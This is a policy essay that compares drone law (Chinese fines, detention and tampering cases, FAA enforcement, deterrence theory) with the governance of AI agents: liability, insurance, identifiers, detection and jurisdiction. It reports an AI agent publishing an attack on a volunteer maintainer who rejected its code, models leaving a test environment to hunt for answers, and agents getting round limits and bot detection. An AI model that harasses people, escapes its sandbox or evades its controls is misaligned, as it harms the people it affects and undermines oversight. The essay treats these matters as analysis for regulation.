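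That approval would have to consider the team's permissions together. One agent might be able to read customers' files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Each looks safe alone, but if they can communicate, they can send private information to anyone. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that Chinese standard-setters have drafted safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, and that there is also a project to develop a mandatory national standard. The consultation on the draft ran for only two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026).

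## Penalties: who is punished, and whether it works

A drone owner in Shenzhen can register under his real name, pay someone to remove the drone's height limit and fly it to 500 metres. Registration and geofencing can't stop that flight, so the authorities have to find and punish him. Chinese law also sets penalties for the person who removed the limit, manufacturers that neglect their duties and, when the pilot is a child, the parents.

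### China's penalties by target

Most of the penalties that officials can impose without going to court are in the Interim Regulations of 2023.

| Who pays | Breach | Ordinary penalty | Serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flying | Drone not registered (Article 47) | Up to 200 yuan | 2,000 to 20,000 yuan |
| Person flying | No approval for controlled airspace, with a drone in the three smallest classes (Article 51) | Up to 500 yuan | Confiscation and 1,000 to 10,000 yuan |
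| Person flying | No licence where the drone requires one (Article 50) | 5,000 to 50,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Guardian | Child breaks the flying rules (Article 50) | 500 to 5,000 yuan | Confiscation of the drone |
| Owner | Changed the drone's limits without recording it (Article 46) | An order to record the change | 2,000 to 20,000 yuan for refusing |
| Manufacturer | No product code (Article 45) | 30,000 to 300,000 yuan and loss of illegal gains | Closure for refusing to comply |

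Police can fine a hobbyist at most 200 yuan (about $29) for an ordinary breach of the rule against unregistered flight. The second band runs from 2,000 to 20,000 yuan, so no fine can fall between 200 and 2,000 yuan. Some press reports wrongly merge the two bands into one range of 200 to 20,000 yuan.

Beijing's police have published the criteria they use to choose between the penalty bands. Someone who stops as soon as an officer tells him to, and has done no harm, falls in the lowest band. If the flight had some harmful effect, the fine is 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. The police can fine someone up to 20,000 yuan if he refuses to comply, has broken the rule several times or has caused more serious harm.

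The same criteria add confiscation of the drone when an unapproved flight in controlled airspace has some harmful effect. Losing a 6,000-yuan drone will hurt the owner more than a 1,000-yuan fine.

Parents are liable because children may fly only the lightest drones and generally need an adult beside them. In July 2026 a minor in Shenzhen flew a drone to 500 metres, and police punished the guardian for poor supervision (Southern Metropolis Daily, 2026).

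The manufacturer's fine is small for a large company, but officials can also confiscate its illegal gains and shut it down. The revised Civil Aviation Law, in force since 1 July 2026, has since put the duty to give each drone a unique code into a higher form of law, according to China Daily's *Amended statute focuses on drone safety* (2025).

The Regulations are lenient towards owners who alter their drones. An owner who changes a drone's height or speed limits is fined only if he then refuses an order to record the change. Product standards also apply to the altered drone, but police have used criminal law against serious tampering.

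### Detention from January 2026

The NPC Standing Committee's *Law on Penalties for Violations of Public Security Administration* (2025) covers offences too minor for the criminal courts, such as brawling or causing a disturbance at a railway station, and lets police detain people without a trial. Since 1 January 2026 it has also covered illegal drone flights. According to 国家应急广播 (2026), China's emergency broadcasting service, the new Article 46 sets five to ten days' detention for anyone who flies a civilian drone in breach of airspace rules if the circumstances are "relatively serious", and ten to fifteen days if the drone illegally crosses the national border.

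An unapproved flight therefore doesn't automatically lead to detention. Police first have to judge it relatively serious, and provinces can differ on what that means. Gansu's provincial police, for example, have written their own criteria for the law's new clauses. Article 46 doesn't provide for a fine, but police can still combine detention with fines and confiscation under the Interim Regulations. Police in Shenzhen detained a man for five days, fined him 1,000 yuan and confiscated the drone after he repeatedly flew it unregistered, once to 300 metres.

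The law also limits who can go to a detention centre. Police normally don't detain people under 16 or over 69, first offenders aged 16 or 17, or women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. If a company breaks the law, police punish the people directly responsible. Under Article 25, police can't impose any of the law's penalties, including detention, if they haven't discovered the offence within six months, though the pilot may still face other penalties.

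Many pilots publicize their illegal flights. One of the Shenzhen offenders twice flew into a no-fly zone and posted the edited footage on a video app. He told police that he had wanted to show off. Shenzhen's police now search online for such videos and trace where the drone took off. This works best on people who fly for attention, because they post the evidence themselves, while smugglers have no reason to post anything.

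### Prosecuting people who remove the limits

On 18 May 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security published ten cases against people who had tampered with drones' flight control systems. Xinhua's *China vows crackdown on illegal drone flight system tampering* (2026) reports that some had helped other people get round height limits and no-fly zones, and some had changed the factory limit on how much a drone could carry. Police had taken "criminal compulsory measures", which can mean anything from bail to arrest, against every suspect. The investigations were still open, so the announcement doesn't show how courts treat tampering.

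A court in Shenzhen sentenced one seller the following month, whom the ministry's cyber police (2026) identify only as Hu. He had cracked the control systems of drones and sold the drones online at a mark-up, making more than 20,000 yuan. The court gave him eight months in prison and a 5,000-yuan fine, and ordered him to give up the money. Southern Metropolis Daily describes what appears to be the same case and puts the number of drones at 15, which would mean a profit of roughly 1,300 yuan on each.

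Hu's crime, illegally controlling a computer information system under Article 285 of the Criminal Law, carries up to three years in prison, or three to seven in especially serious cases. A customer who flies one of these drones in controlled airspace may face a fine of no more than 500 yuan. Police have also used criminal law against the most reckless pilots. A commentary on the Huanqiu news site (2026) describes a man who removed his drone's height limit and flew it to more than 3,200 metres. Police suspect him of endangering public safety by dangerous means, which carries three to ten years in prison even if nobody is hurt.

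### What enforcement costs lawful pilots

The ministry began a national campaign against very high illegal flights in December 2025. Rumours soon spread online that anyone who flew a drone would be arrested. The Huanqiu commentary calls this a "drone panic" and says the campaign targets a very small number of offenders. That may be true of the criminal cases, but police were also fining ordinary hobbyists. Caixin's *China Drone Sales Slump as Police Tighten Grip on Unauthorized Flights* (2026) reports that hobbyists are sharing penalty notices on social media, typically for 200 to 500 yuan, and that drone makers say sales have fallen sharply.

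Some of those lost sales are a real loss to people who would have flown lawfully. A woman who wants to film her village, for example, may decide that a drone isn't worth the risk if she can't tell which flights will get her into trouble. Other lost sales may have been to people who would have flown where they shouldn't, in which case the law worked as intended. We can't tell from sales figures how many were of each kind.

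The new detention rule can't explain the whole decline either. An AI-generated summary on the page of Caixin's *China Tightens Rules for Freewheeling Drone Hobbyists* (2026) dates the drop to the middle of 2025, months before the rule took effect. Nobody has published a count of illegal flights before and after January 2026, so it isn't yet possible to show that detention has reduced them.

### Large American fines, seldom imposed

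The FAA (2026) can fine an American drone operator up to $75,000 per violation. In February 2026 it announced that it had stepped up enforcement during the previous year, and listed fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025. The largest was for flying a drone near emergency aircraft during a wildfire, and a flight near the stadium during the 2023 Super Bowl cost its operator $14,790. The agency also suspended or revoked the licences of eight pilots.

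These penalties are few for a country with more than a million registered drones. Even if all 18 fines had been for stadium flights, they would equal only about 0.6% of the 2,845 incursions that the National Football League counted in its 2023 season.

But fines don't show how often police find a pilot, because officers say they usually settle the matter with a conversation. The FAA may never contact a pilot who lands the drone and apologises. Penalties can also be slow. The wildfire flight took place in April 2023, so if the FAA imposed the fine in 2025, it came at least 20 months later. In 2026 the agency changed its policy to require legal action when a flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. That should lead to more cases if the FAA can identify the pilots.

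### Why the chance of being caught matters

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the penalty by the chance of having to pay it. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this idea in 1968. The chances in the table below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Fine | Chance of being caught | Expected cost of one illegal flight |
|---|---|---|
| 500 yuan | 1% | 5 yuan |
| 20,000 yuan | 1% | 200 yuan |
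| 2,000 yuan | 10% | 200 yuan |
| 20,000 yuan | 10% | 2,000 yuan |

Suppose an estate agent can earn an extra 300 yuan by filming a flat near an airport. A 20,000-yuan fine with a 1% chance of being caught has an expected cost of only 200 yuan, so he still expects to gain 100 yuan from the flight. In theory, the government could deter him equally well by doubling the fine or doubling the chance of catching him, since either would raise the expected cost to 400 yuan.

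In practice, raising a fine adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the offender can pay. If a pilot has only 5,000 yuan, a fine of 200,000 is no worse for him than one of 20,000. With a 1% chance of being caught, he can expect to lose at most 50 yuan. At 10% he can expect to lose 500, which is enough to stop him. Detention avoids this problem because a poor person can serve five days as well as a rich one, but a government can't lengthen it indefinitely for a flight that hurt nobody. Catching a pilot in the act also ends the flight, which a larger fine can't do. People who act on impulse may not think about a large, unlikely penalty at all.

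The chance of being caught is the chance that someone notices the flight multiplied by the chance that someone then identifies the pilot. If people notice half of all illegal flights and police can identify the pilot in 2% of those cases, the overall chance is 1%. Noticing every flight would raise it only to 2%, while identifying the pilot in half of the noticed flights would raise it to 25%. This is the best argument for Remote ID as an enforcement tool, although it doesn't help police identify pilots who switch off the signal.

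A case in Shanghai suggests how low the real chance of being caught may be. GMT8 Press' *Man was detained for more than 50 high-altitude "black flights"* (2026) describes a photographer who cracked his drone's controls and made more than 50 very high flights in Shanghai and several provinces, one of them above 2,700 metres, before police detained him. That is one detention in about 50 flights, and the average across all such pilots would be lower because it would include those who are never caught.

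### Who should pay when an agent does harm

Drone law assumes that a person decided to fly. 检察日报 (2025), the newspaper of China's prosecutors, warned that drones that can make their own decisions would seriously challenge police and courts. It also raised the possibility that drones could use a network to remove their own programmed limits. This problem is already common with AI agents, whose operators often haven't chosen the act that caused the harm and may not know about it.

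Suppose the parcel company's invoice agent wrongly tells a supplier's bank that the supplier is a fraudster. The bank freezes the account for a week, which costs the supplier £40,000. The supplier could try to recover the money from the parcel company, the provider, or anyone who sold the company a tool that removed the agent's safeguards.

The parcel company is the obvious first choice to penalize, since *When AI Speaks for Itself*, a guide by the law firm Bennett Jones, places liability on those who deploy an agent. In a 2024 case described in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer.

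Claims against providers are less settled. In 2025 an American court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT generated. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the claim failed on fairly conventional grounds and left important questions open. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. If it wins, providers may have to pay for harm even where no customer was involved.

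What the supplier has to prove depends on the kind of liability. Under fault-based liability, it must show that somebody was careless, perhaps by letting the agent write to banks without review. The parcel company might reply that nobody could have predicted the message. *Law at the Speed of AI* rejects that defence because enough agents have publicly exceeded their instructions for this kind of harm to be foreseeable, even if the exact mistake was not. The supplier would still have trouble proving carelessness, because the records that would show it belong to the parcel company and the provider.

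Under strict liability, the supplier would need to prove only that the company's agent caused the loss. This is fairer to someone who never agreed to deal with an agent, and it makes the company consider how much it uses agents as well as how carefully. But a company that took every reasonable precaution would pay as much as one that took none. Strict liability would also greatly change how United States law treats false statements. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that American defamation law requires fault and presumes a human speaker whom the victim can identify.

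For businesses, the best starting point is probably to hold the operator strictly liable and let it recover from the provider if the product was defective. A victim usually knows which company's agent harmed him but can't be expected to work out what each of its suppliers did. The operator chose the agent's job and permissions, and has a contract with the provider. The same rule could ruin an individual like the traveller from Leeds, since one mistake by a cheap agent could cost more than she owns.

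### Insurance and revocation

Insurance could make strict liability bearable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one session in a million causes a loss of £10,000. At 50,000 sessions a day, the parcel company would cause such a loss about every 20 days and pay roughly £180,000 a year. That is one penny per session, which an insurer could easily collect.

But nobody knows the real rate. The Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine article *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* calls questions about harm from agents "uncharted waters" for actuaries. Losses may also occur at the same time. Two drones rarely crash for the same reason on the same day, whereas one faulty update could make thousands of companies' agents send false accusations on the same morning. An insurer that had priced each company's risk separately might be unable to pay all the claims.

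China requires liability insurance for all commercial drone flights, and for non-commercial flights by drones above the light class. A company that flies without it can be fined 2,000 to 20,000 yuan and, in serious cases, lose its operating certificate. A similar rule for AI agents could require businesses to carry insurance but exempt someone using an agent to book a holiday. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that governments will discourage people from using agents at all if they impose strict liability before operators have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

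When an operator can't pay a fine, a government can take away the means of doing further harm. It can revoke a commercial pilot's licence, but a hobbyist with a light drone in China has no licence to lose, which is one reason confiscation is useful. Confiscation has no good equivalent for software, because taking one copy leaves the others. A provider can close an operator's account, but the operator can open one with a competitor. Closing accounts would work better if providers shared the names of banned operators, though a wrongly banned person would then lose access everywhere and need a quick way to appeal.

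### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a long post attacking Shambaugh by name. Willison (2026), a software developer who was not involved, described the rejected change and the agent's reply on 12 February.

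Nobody came forward as the agent's operator at first. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

Six days after the attack, the operator contacted Shambaugh but stayed anonymous, according to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (archived by the AI Incident Database, 2026). The operator described the project as a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The agent ran on OpenClaw inside a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional".

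Much of this comes from an unidentified person with a reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one informed man's estimates, but the legal problem is much the same in all three cases, because he couldn't identify the person involved in any of them.

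The case is a hard test for every kind of liability, because Shambaugh couldn't get compensation without the operator's name. The operator may well have been careless, since they let an agent publish without review and left it running for six days after the attack. Strict liability would have spared Shambaugh from proving this. He might have sued an unknown defendant and asked a court to order GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, to hand over what it knew about the account. He also wrote that he had found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them. The case therefore shows that an ordinary victim couldn't find the operator quickly, not that the operator was impossible to find.

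Suing a provider would not have been much easier. Shambaugh didn't know which models the agent had used, and each provider could have replied that another company's model wrote the post. Compulsory insurance might have helped if it had included a common fund. British motor insurers jointly pay for a fund that compensates victims of untraceable drivers, and AI providers could contribute to a similar one for untraceable agents. But money would not have undone the harm. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the German internet research institute HIIG, points out that such attacks can become a permanent part of the digital record. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account later went quiet.

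Around the same time, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site took the article down and admitted the mistake. The quotations were also AI-generated falsehoods about him, but in this case he knew whom to ask for a correction.

Everyone noticed the agent's attack, but the chance of identifying its operator was close to zero, so a larger penalty would have added very little deterrence. A label linking the agent to a name, even if only a court could unlock the name, would have added much more.

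### Punishing the supplier instead of the user

If users are hard to identify, governments might do better to pursue the people who sell ways around the safeguards. Sellers have to advertise, so police can find them by looking where customers look. Stopping one seller may also prevent many offences. Hu apparently supplied 15 drones, and finding him was probably easier than waiting to catch 15 pilots while they were flying.

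Much of the necessary law already exists. China's public-security law lets police detain someone for up to 15 days for supplying tools made specifically to break into or take control of computer systems, if the tools cause harm. A business that sold agents with stolen logins could fall under such a rule, and police wouldn't need a register of agents to enforce it. A foreign seller would be harder to reach, though it would still need a way to take payment.

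The drone precedent is weaker for suppliers who don't sell anything. Someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model once and post the result for free, and thousands of people can copy it before anyone objects. Arresting the person who posted it won't delete those copies. Hu, by contrast, had to obtain and sell each drone, and police recovered several of those he had sold.

Circumvention is also harder to define for AI models than for drones. A Chinese drone's height limit matches a legal limit, so removing it helps the owner break the law. Many of an AI model's safeguards only enforce a company's policy. One provider's model may refuse to write an insulting poem that another's will write, and a novelist who gets round the refusal has harmed nobody. Safety researchers also remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a broad offence would cover them as well as criminals.

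Some dangerous agents don't need a circumvention tool. Shambaugh found no sign that MJ Rathbun's operator had used the usual tricks for defeating a model's safeguards. The agent's plain-English instructions called it a "scientific programming God", told it not to back down and encouraged it to champion free speech. A ban on selling circumvention tools would not have affected that operator.

Punishing suppliers therefore carries over from drones to AI agents better than punishing users does when the supplier is a business that can be shut down and its product has little legitimate use. Examples include forged agent credentials and provider accounts sold under borrowed names. Both help operators hide, so prosecuting the sellers would also make operators easier to identify and punish. For free tools and ordinary instructions, governments would still have to find the user.

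## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Someone who wants to regulate AI agents in the way governments regulate drones has to assume five things:

1. An AI agent, like a drone, is one lasting object that a register or a label can refer to.
2. A few companies make most agents, and governments can give those companies orders.
3. Other people can detect an agent that carries no label.
4. One government has authority over the place where an agent acts.
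5. An agent does not itself look for ways past its limits.

If all five premises were true, registration, identification, geofencing and penalties should work about as well for agents as they do for drones. A false premise would weaken only some of these tools. For example, if unlabelled agents were impossible to detect, a register could still work, but Remote ID would lose much of its value because nobody could find the agents that weren't using it. Geofencing depends on a company being able to build it in and on the machine not searching for ways around it.

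### Copies that share a key

A drone keeps the same serial number until it is scrapped, but an operator can quickly copy an AI agent, give each copy different instructions, and delete them all before anyone complains. Even a single instance may change substantially as it works. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers might one day need to refer to a short period of an instance's running time.

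A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by tracking operators and their cryptographic keys instead of copies. Ten thousand copies of a shopping agent may sign with the same key, spend from the same bank account and work for the same person. Chan and colleagues treat instances as independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as a user's bank account. The account is therefore a good place to add up what the copies do.

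Drone law doesn't always tie identification to a single lasting object either. The European Union gives an operator one number for a whole fleet, and an American owner can move an add-on transmitter from one drone to another.

But a thief can copy an agent's key along with its software, and the stolen copy will then pass every check. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a chip that signs requests without revealing it, or by leaving the key with the provider.

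Knowing who operates an agent also doesn't reveal how many others that person runs. Someone who wants to fly 10,000 drones has to buy, store and charge them, and the seller would probably notice the order, but someone who wants to run 10,000 agents only has to pay for the computing. Chan and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* about Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a network, such as an online voting system. They note that an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. To protect a vote, the system would also have to check that a different person was behind each ballot.

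So the premise is false for copies, but it is close enough to true for operators to support a register of operators and limits on how much each one may do. An instance's identifier is still less informative than a drone's serial code, because the instance may be gone by the time anyone looks it up.

### One dominant manufacturer, and models that anyone can run

Few consumer industries are as concentrated as drone manufacturing. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that DJI made more than 96% of the drones that ASSURE's researchers detected in the United States in data through November 2025. Skydio, an American competitor, made slightly more than 1%. The sensors, at 64 locations, detected only drones that broadcast Remote ID. They missed many home-built drones, so the figure probably overstates DJI's share. Estimates based on sales are lower. DroneXL puts DJI's share at 76% to 90% in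 the United States, while The Drone Girl's *DJI still dominates the 2025 drone market* (2025) puts it at 70% to 80% of the world's civilian market.

DJI's dominance may be weakening in some places. Dedrone, which sells counter-drone equipment, reports in its white paper *The Current & Future State of Airspace Defense* that DJI made 83% of the drones it detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025, down from 95% in the same months of 2024. The share of home-built drones rose more than fourfold to nearly 10%. These figures include conflict zones, where people build drones as weapons, so they are a poor guide to what hobbyists fly elsewhere.

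A government that can influence DJI can influence most drones, but it also depends on DJI's decisions. When the company stopped blocking flights near airports, a large share of the American fleet lost that safeguard. The US government can't easily give orders to a Chinese company, but it can restrict access to the American market. In December 2025 it banned new foreign-made models, though shops could still sell models it had already authorized, according to CKGSB, a Chinese business school.

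Hosted AI services are concentrated in a similar way. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. If governments required these three companies to serve only products whose operators had registered, the rule would reach most of the agents in the survey. But the survey selected prominent agents, many from large companies, so the pattern may differ among small ones.

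No such company stands between an open-weight model and someone who runs it on their own computer. How much that matters depends partly on how far these models trail the best hosted ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

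Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on these systems, put the average gap at four months for general ability in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it to be about eight months behind. These studies tested different skills and models at different times, so the figures don't form a trend, but all of them are under a year.

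A rule that applied only to hosted models would therefore keep a new ability away from unregistered operators for some months. Many of them would wait longer, because the largest open-weight models need expensive computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. The delay doesn't matter for many harms. For example, a fraudster doesn't need a new model if last year's could write a convincing scam message.

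However, many people who use open-weight models don't run them at home. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI systems. Developers who use a model this way are a company's customers, and a government could require that company to check their identities. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but their choices show that a government could still regulate some use of open-weight models.

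Drone law also leaves a gap, because people can build drones from parts and not register them. But each home-built drone takes money, time and some skill, and it may fly worse than a factory-built one. A downloaded AI model is identical to the one its developer released, and each further copy costs almost nothing. The people with the most reason to avoid registration therefore have a much better way to do so with AI agents than with drones.

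American policy has so far concentrated on the companies that are easiest to reach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models, but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Starting with closed models is sensible because the best of them are ahead of open ones, but stopping there would be like having a drone law that applied only to DJI.

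### Spotting an agent that carries no label

A drone with its Remote ID switched off still reflects light and radar, makes noise and usually exchanges radio signals with its controller, but none of these reliably reveals it. Dedrone found more than 80% of the drones it detected in 2025 by radio, but a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable gives off no radio signal. Radar can miss small drones because they fly low and slowly and may look no bigger than birds.

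People also have trouble seeing drones. DroneXL reports that nearly half of the position data in the ASSURE study came from hovering drones. The researchers warned that these are hard for pilots of other aircraft to spot, because pilots tend to notice movement at the edge of their vision. About 45% of flights took place over areas with no residents, where there may be nobody to see the drone. Even so, a person who does see a drone knows what it is, and an airport can buy better sensors.

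Unlike a drone, an AI agent has no visible body, and it may use the same browser as a person. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and used home or local internet addresses. The company behind one agent, Browser Use, advertises that the agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

Researchers have had some success in recognising agents by their behaviour. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website and observed seven browsing agents and a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on it. Technical details of the browser were of limited help because several agents shared the same ones. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. Wang's method detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught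 one.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also distinguished the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, which left almost identical network traces, by how they moved the mouse and pressed keys. In one test, a button appeared only when the visitor moved the mouse over a panel, and just two of the agents clicked it. The researchers could identify all six agents they targeted, although one, Skyvern, moved the mouse much as a person would.

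Ordinary bot detectors do worse partly because they have only two categories, human and bot. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested three such detectors, which misclassified between 30% and 39% of AI agents as human. Adding a separate category for AI agents eliminated this error in the test. The agents could be identified because their browser-control software sent clicks and keystrokes as commands inside the page, whereas a person's come from a physical mouse or keyboard.

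An operator who knows which signs a detector looks for may be able to change them. If the signs come from the browser-control software, he could look for software that imitates a physical mouse more closely. These studies tested known agents in controlled conditions, so they show that websites could recognise many of today's agents, but not that websites could recognise an agent whose operator was determined to hide it. An agent that sends emails or connects directly to a service's software leaves no mouse movements to study.

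Detectors can also mistake people for agents. Suppose, as an invented example, that unlabelled agents make 20,000 of a shop's million visits. A detector that catches 95% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits would flag 19,000 agent visits and 9,800 human ones, so a seemingly accurate detector could turn away thousands of customers. Many blind people who browse with a screen reader would be at greater risk, because they rely on the keyboard more than the mouse, as did most of the agents in *Whose Agent Are You?*

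A website can sometimes protect itself without knowing whether a visitor is a person or a program. A bank that sees 500 payments leave an account in a minute can pause them whether an agent, a person or an older kind of program sent them. It can also ask everyone for a credential before a large transfer, though asking more widely would reduce people's anonymity. These measures work where harm is visible in one place, but they would not help someone decide whether a stranger who has been friendly to them for six weeks is a person.

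### Four countries and one victim

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind modern aviation law, each country has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The pilot of a drone flying there is usually in that country too. According to DroneXL, more than 92% of flights in the ASSURE data stayed within half a nautical mile (about 930 metres) of the pilot, so the pilot, the drone and anyone it hits will normally be in the same town. There are exceptions, particularly in war. Dedrone describes how Ukraine hid 117 explosive drones in cargo trucks and used them to attack air bases deep inside Russia in June 2025.

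The user of an AI agent is often far from the people it affects. Suppose a man in Brazil uses an American company's agent to trick a widow in Osaka out of her savings, and the agent runs on a server in Ireland. Brazil can arrest him, the United States can order the provider to close his account, and Ireland can seize the records on the server. Japan has the best reason to act, but its police need help from at least one of the other governments. A register in Japan wouldn't contain the man's name, and if the agent carried no label, the police would first have to work out which government to ask.

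Japan can still regulate the businesses that the agent has to deal with. It could require its banks to hold any large transfer requested by an agent without a recognised credential. That might save the widow's money if the agent had access to her account. It wouldn't help if the agent had persuaded her to make the transfer herself, because the bank would see only a customer using her own password.

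Governments can also regulate providers where they are based. American companies developed 21 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey, and Chinese companies developed five, so rules in those two countries would reach most of the prominent providers wherever their customers lived. This is the closest agents come to being under a single government's authority, but Japan, for example, would have to rely on the United States or China to protect its residents. Such rules would also do little about a downloaded model running in a third country.

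A credential also has to work across borders. The agent code that Estonia plans to issue would be useless to a Japanese bank unless Japan had agreed to recognise it and the bank could check it. Aviation has a UN agency, ICAO, where governments agree on common standards. The IETF can standardise how agents sign requests, but it can't oblige a government to help with another country's investigation.

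### Machines that find a way round

A drone goes where its pilot, its program, the wind or a fault takes it. Pilots often break limits. DroneXL reports that in the areas where the FAA publishes a grid of altitude limits, 58% of the flights in the ASSURE data exceeded them, though some of those pilots may have had individual permission. But a drone that reaches a geofence doesn't itself try another route, look for a flaw in the map or switch off its transmitter.

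AI agents sometimes do the equivalent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an attack in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the attack involved its models, which had left their test environment to look for the test's answers.

An agent can behave this way without anything like a human wish to escape. Staufer and colleagues say they use words such as "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without attributing intentions to the software. An agent tries different steps until one brings it closer to finishing its task. If a forbidden step would work, and neither training nor an outside control stops the agent, it may take that step.

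A geofence is useful mainly because it stops careless pilots, and its manufacturer can assume that the drone itself won't try to get around it. A capable agent can try to get around its own limits, as a person might crack a drone's height limit. Its controls therefore have to withstand many attempts, perhaps by methods their designers hadn't thought of.

Labels are at risk for the same reason. If a shop turns away agents that identify themselves, an agent trying to buy a suitcase may succeed on its next attempt by leaving out the label, even if its operator never told it to.

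The best protection is to keep the controls where the agent can't change them, as when a bank enforces a spending cap. A provider can protect labels the same way, by adding the signature after a request has left the agent. This protection depends on the security of the systems that provide it, and an agent skilled at finding software flaws is a greater threat to that security than a drone is.

The difference between drones and agents matters less for everyday work. An agent that books hotels may have neither the skill nor the access to get around its restrictions, and most of the overstepping researchers have measured was smaller, such as reading files the job didn't require. A regulator could reasonably treat such an agent much like a drone. Drone law offers no model for the most capable agents, especially those with tools for attacking computers, because nobody has had to write rules for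 a drone that looks for gaps in them.

### Where agents are easier to govern

In some respects, software is easier to control than an aircraft. A provider can record every instruction its agent receives, every action the agent takes and every reply it gets. Remote ID reports little more than where a drone and its pilot are, so an investigator has to guess what the pilot was trying to do. With an agent's log, an investigator could see that a customer asked for a refund, and that the agent misread the policy and then sent the wrong email.

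Providers differ in how much of this they show. In Staufer and colleagues' survey, ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six gave only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or told users only when they had reached a limit. A provider may keep fuller records than it shows users, but outsiders can't assume that it does. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from the process that led to the action, so a record of what it did is better evidence than its explanation.

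Withdrawing permission can also be faster for AI agents than for drones. Chan and colleagues propose certificates that list what data an agent collects, which tools it can use and how much it may do without supervision. If an agent proved unsafe, the issuer could revoke its certificate, and services that checked the certificate every time they dealt with the agent would immediately stop accepting it. An authority that cancels a drone's registration mid-flight has to be more careful, because someone still has to land the drone.

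Stopping an agent is also physically safer than stopping a drone, which may fall on somebody if its motors stop above a street. A provider can pause an agent between steps, check what it was doing and let it continue if the alarm was false. The agent may leave a job half done, but an operator can often fix that. It is therefore reasonable to stop an agent on weaker evidence than would justify bringing down a drone.

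Current products also lack some stop controls that are already possible. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act by themselves but had no documented stop control, and some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not individual ones. A government could require a stop control for each agent without waiting for a new invention.

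Nearly all of these advantages depend on a provider or another party cooperating. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch off the log, ignore a revoked certificate and keep the agent running, whereas a drone's battery limits how long it can fly.

### Companies, bank accounts and phone cards

Governments had other ways of connecting acts to people long before they regulated drones. Company registers, banks' checks on their customers and real-name registration of SIM cards all do part of what a system for AI agents would have to do.

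| Premise | Drone law | Company registers | Bank customer checks | Real-name SIM cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something lasting to identify | The drone | The company, even if all its staff change | The customer, across many payments | The subscriber, across many calls |
| Someone to compel | A few manufacturers | Directors and the registry | Licensed banks | Licensed mobile networks |
| Detection without a label | By eye, radar or radio, with gaps | Weak if owners hide behind others | Good inside banks, poor for cash | Good on the network, poor for internet calls |
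| One government in charge | Usually | Often not | Often not, but standards are shared | Usually, except for foreign cards |
| No search for ways past limits | True of the drone | False | True of the money, not the customer | True of the phone, not the caller |

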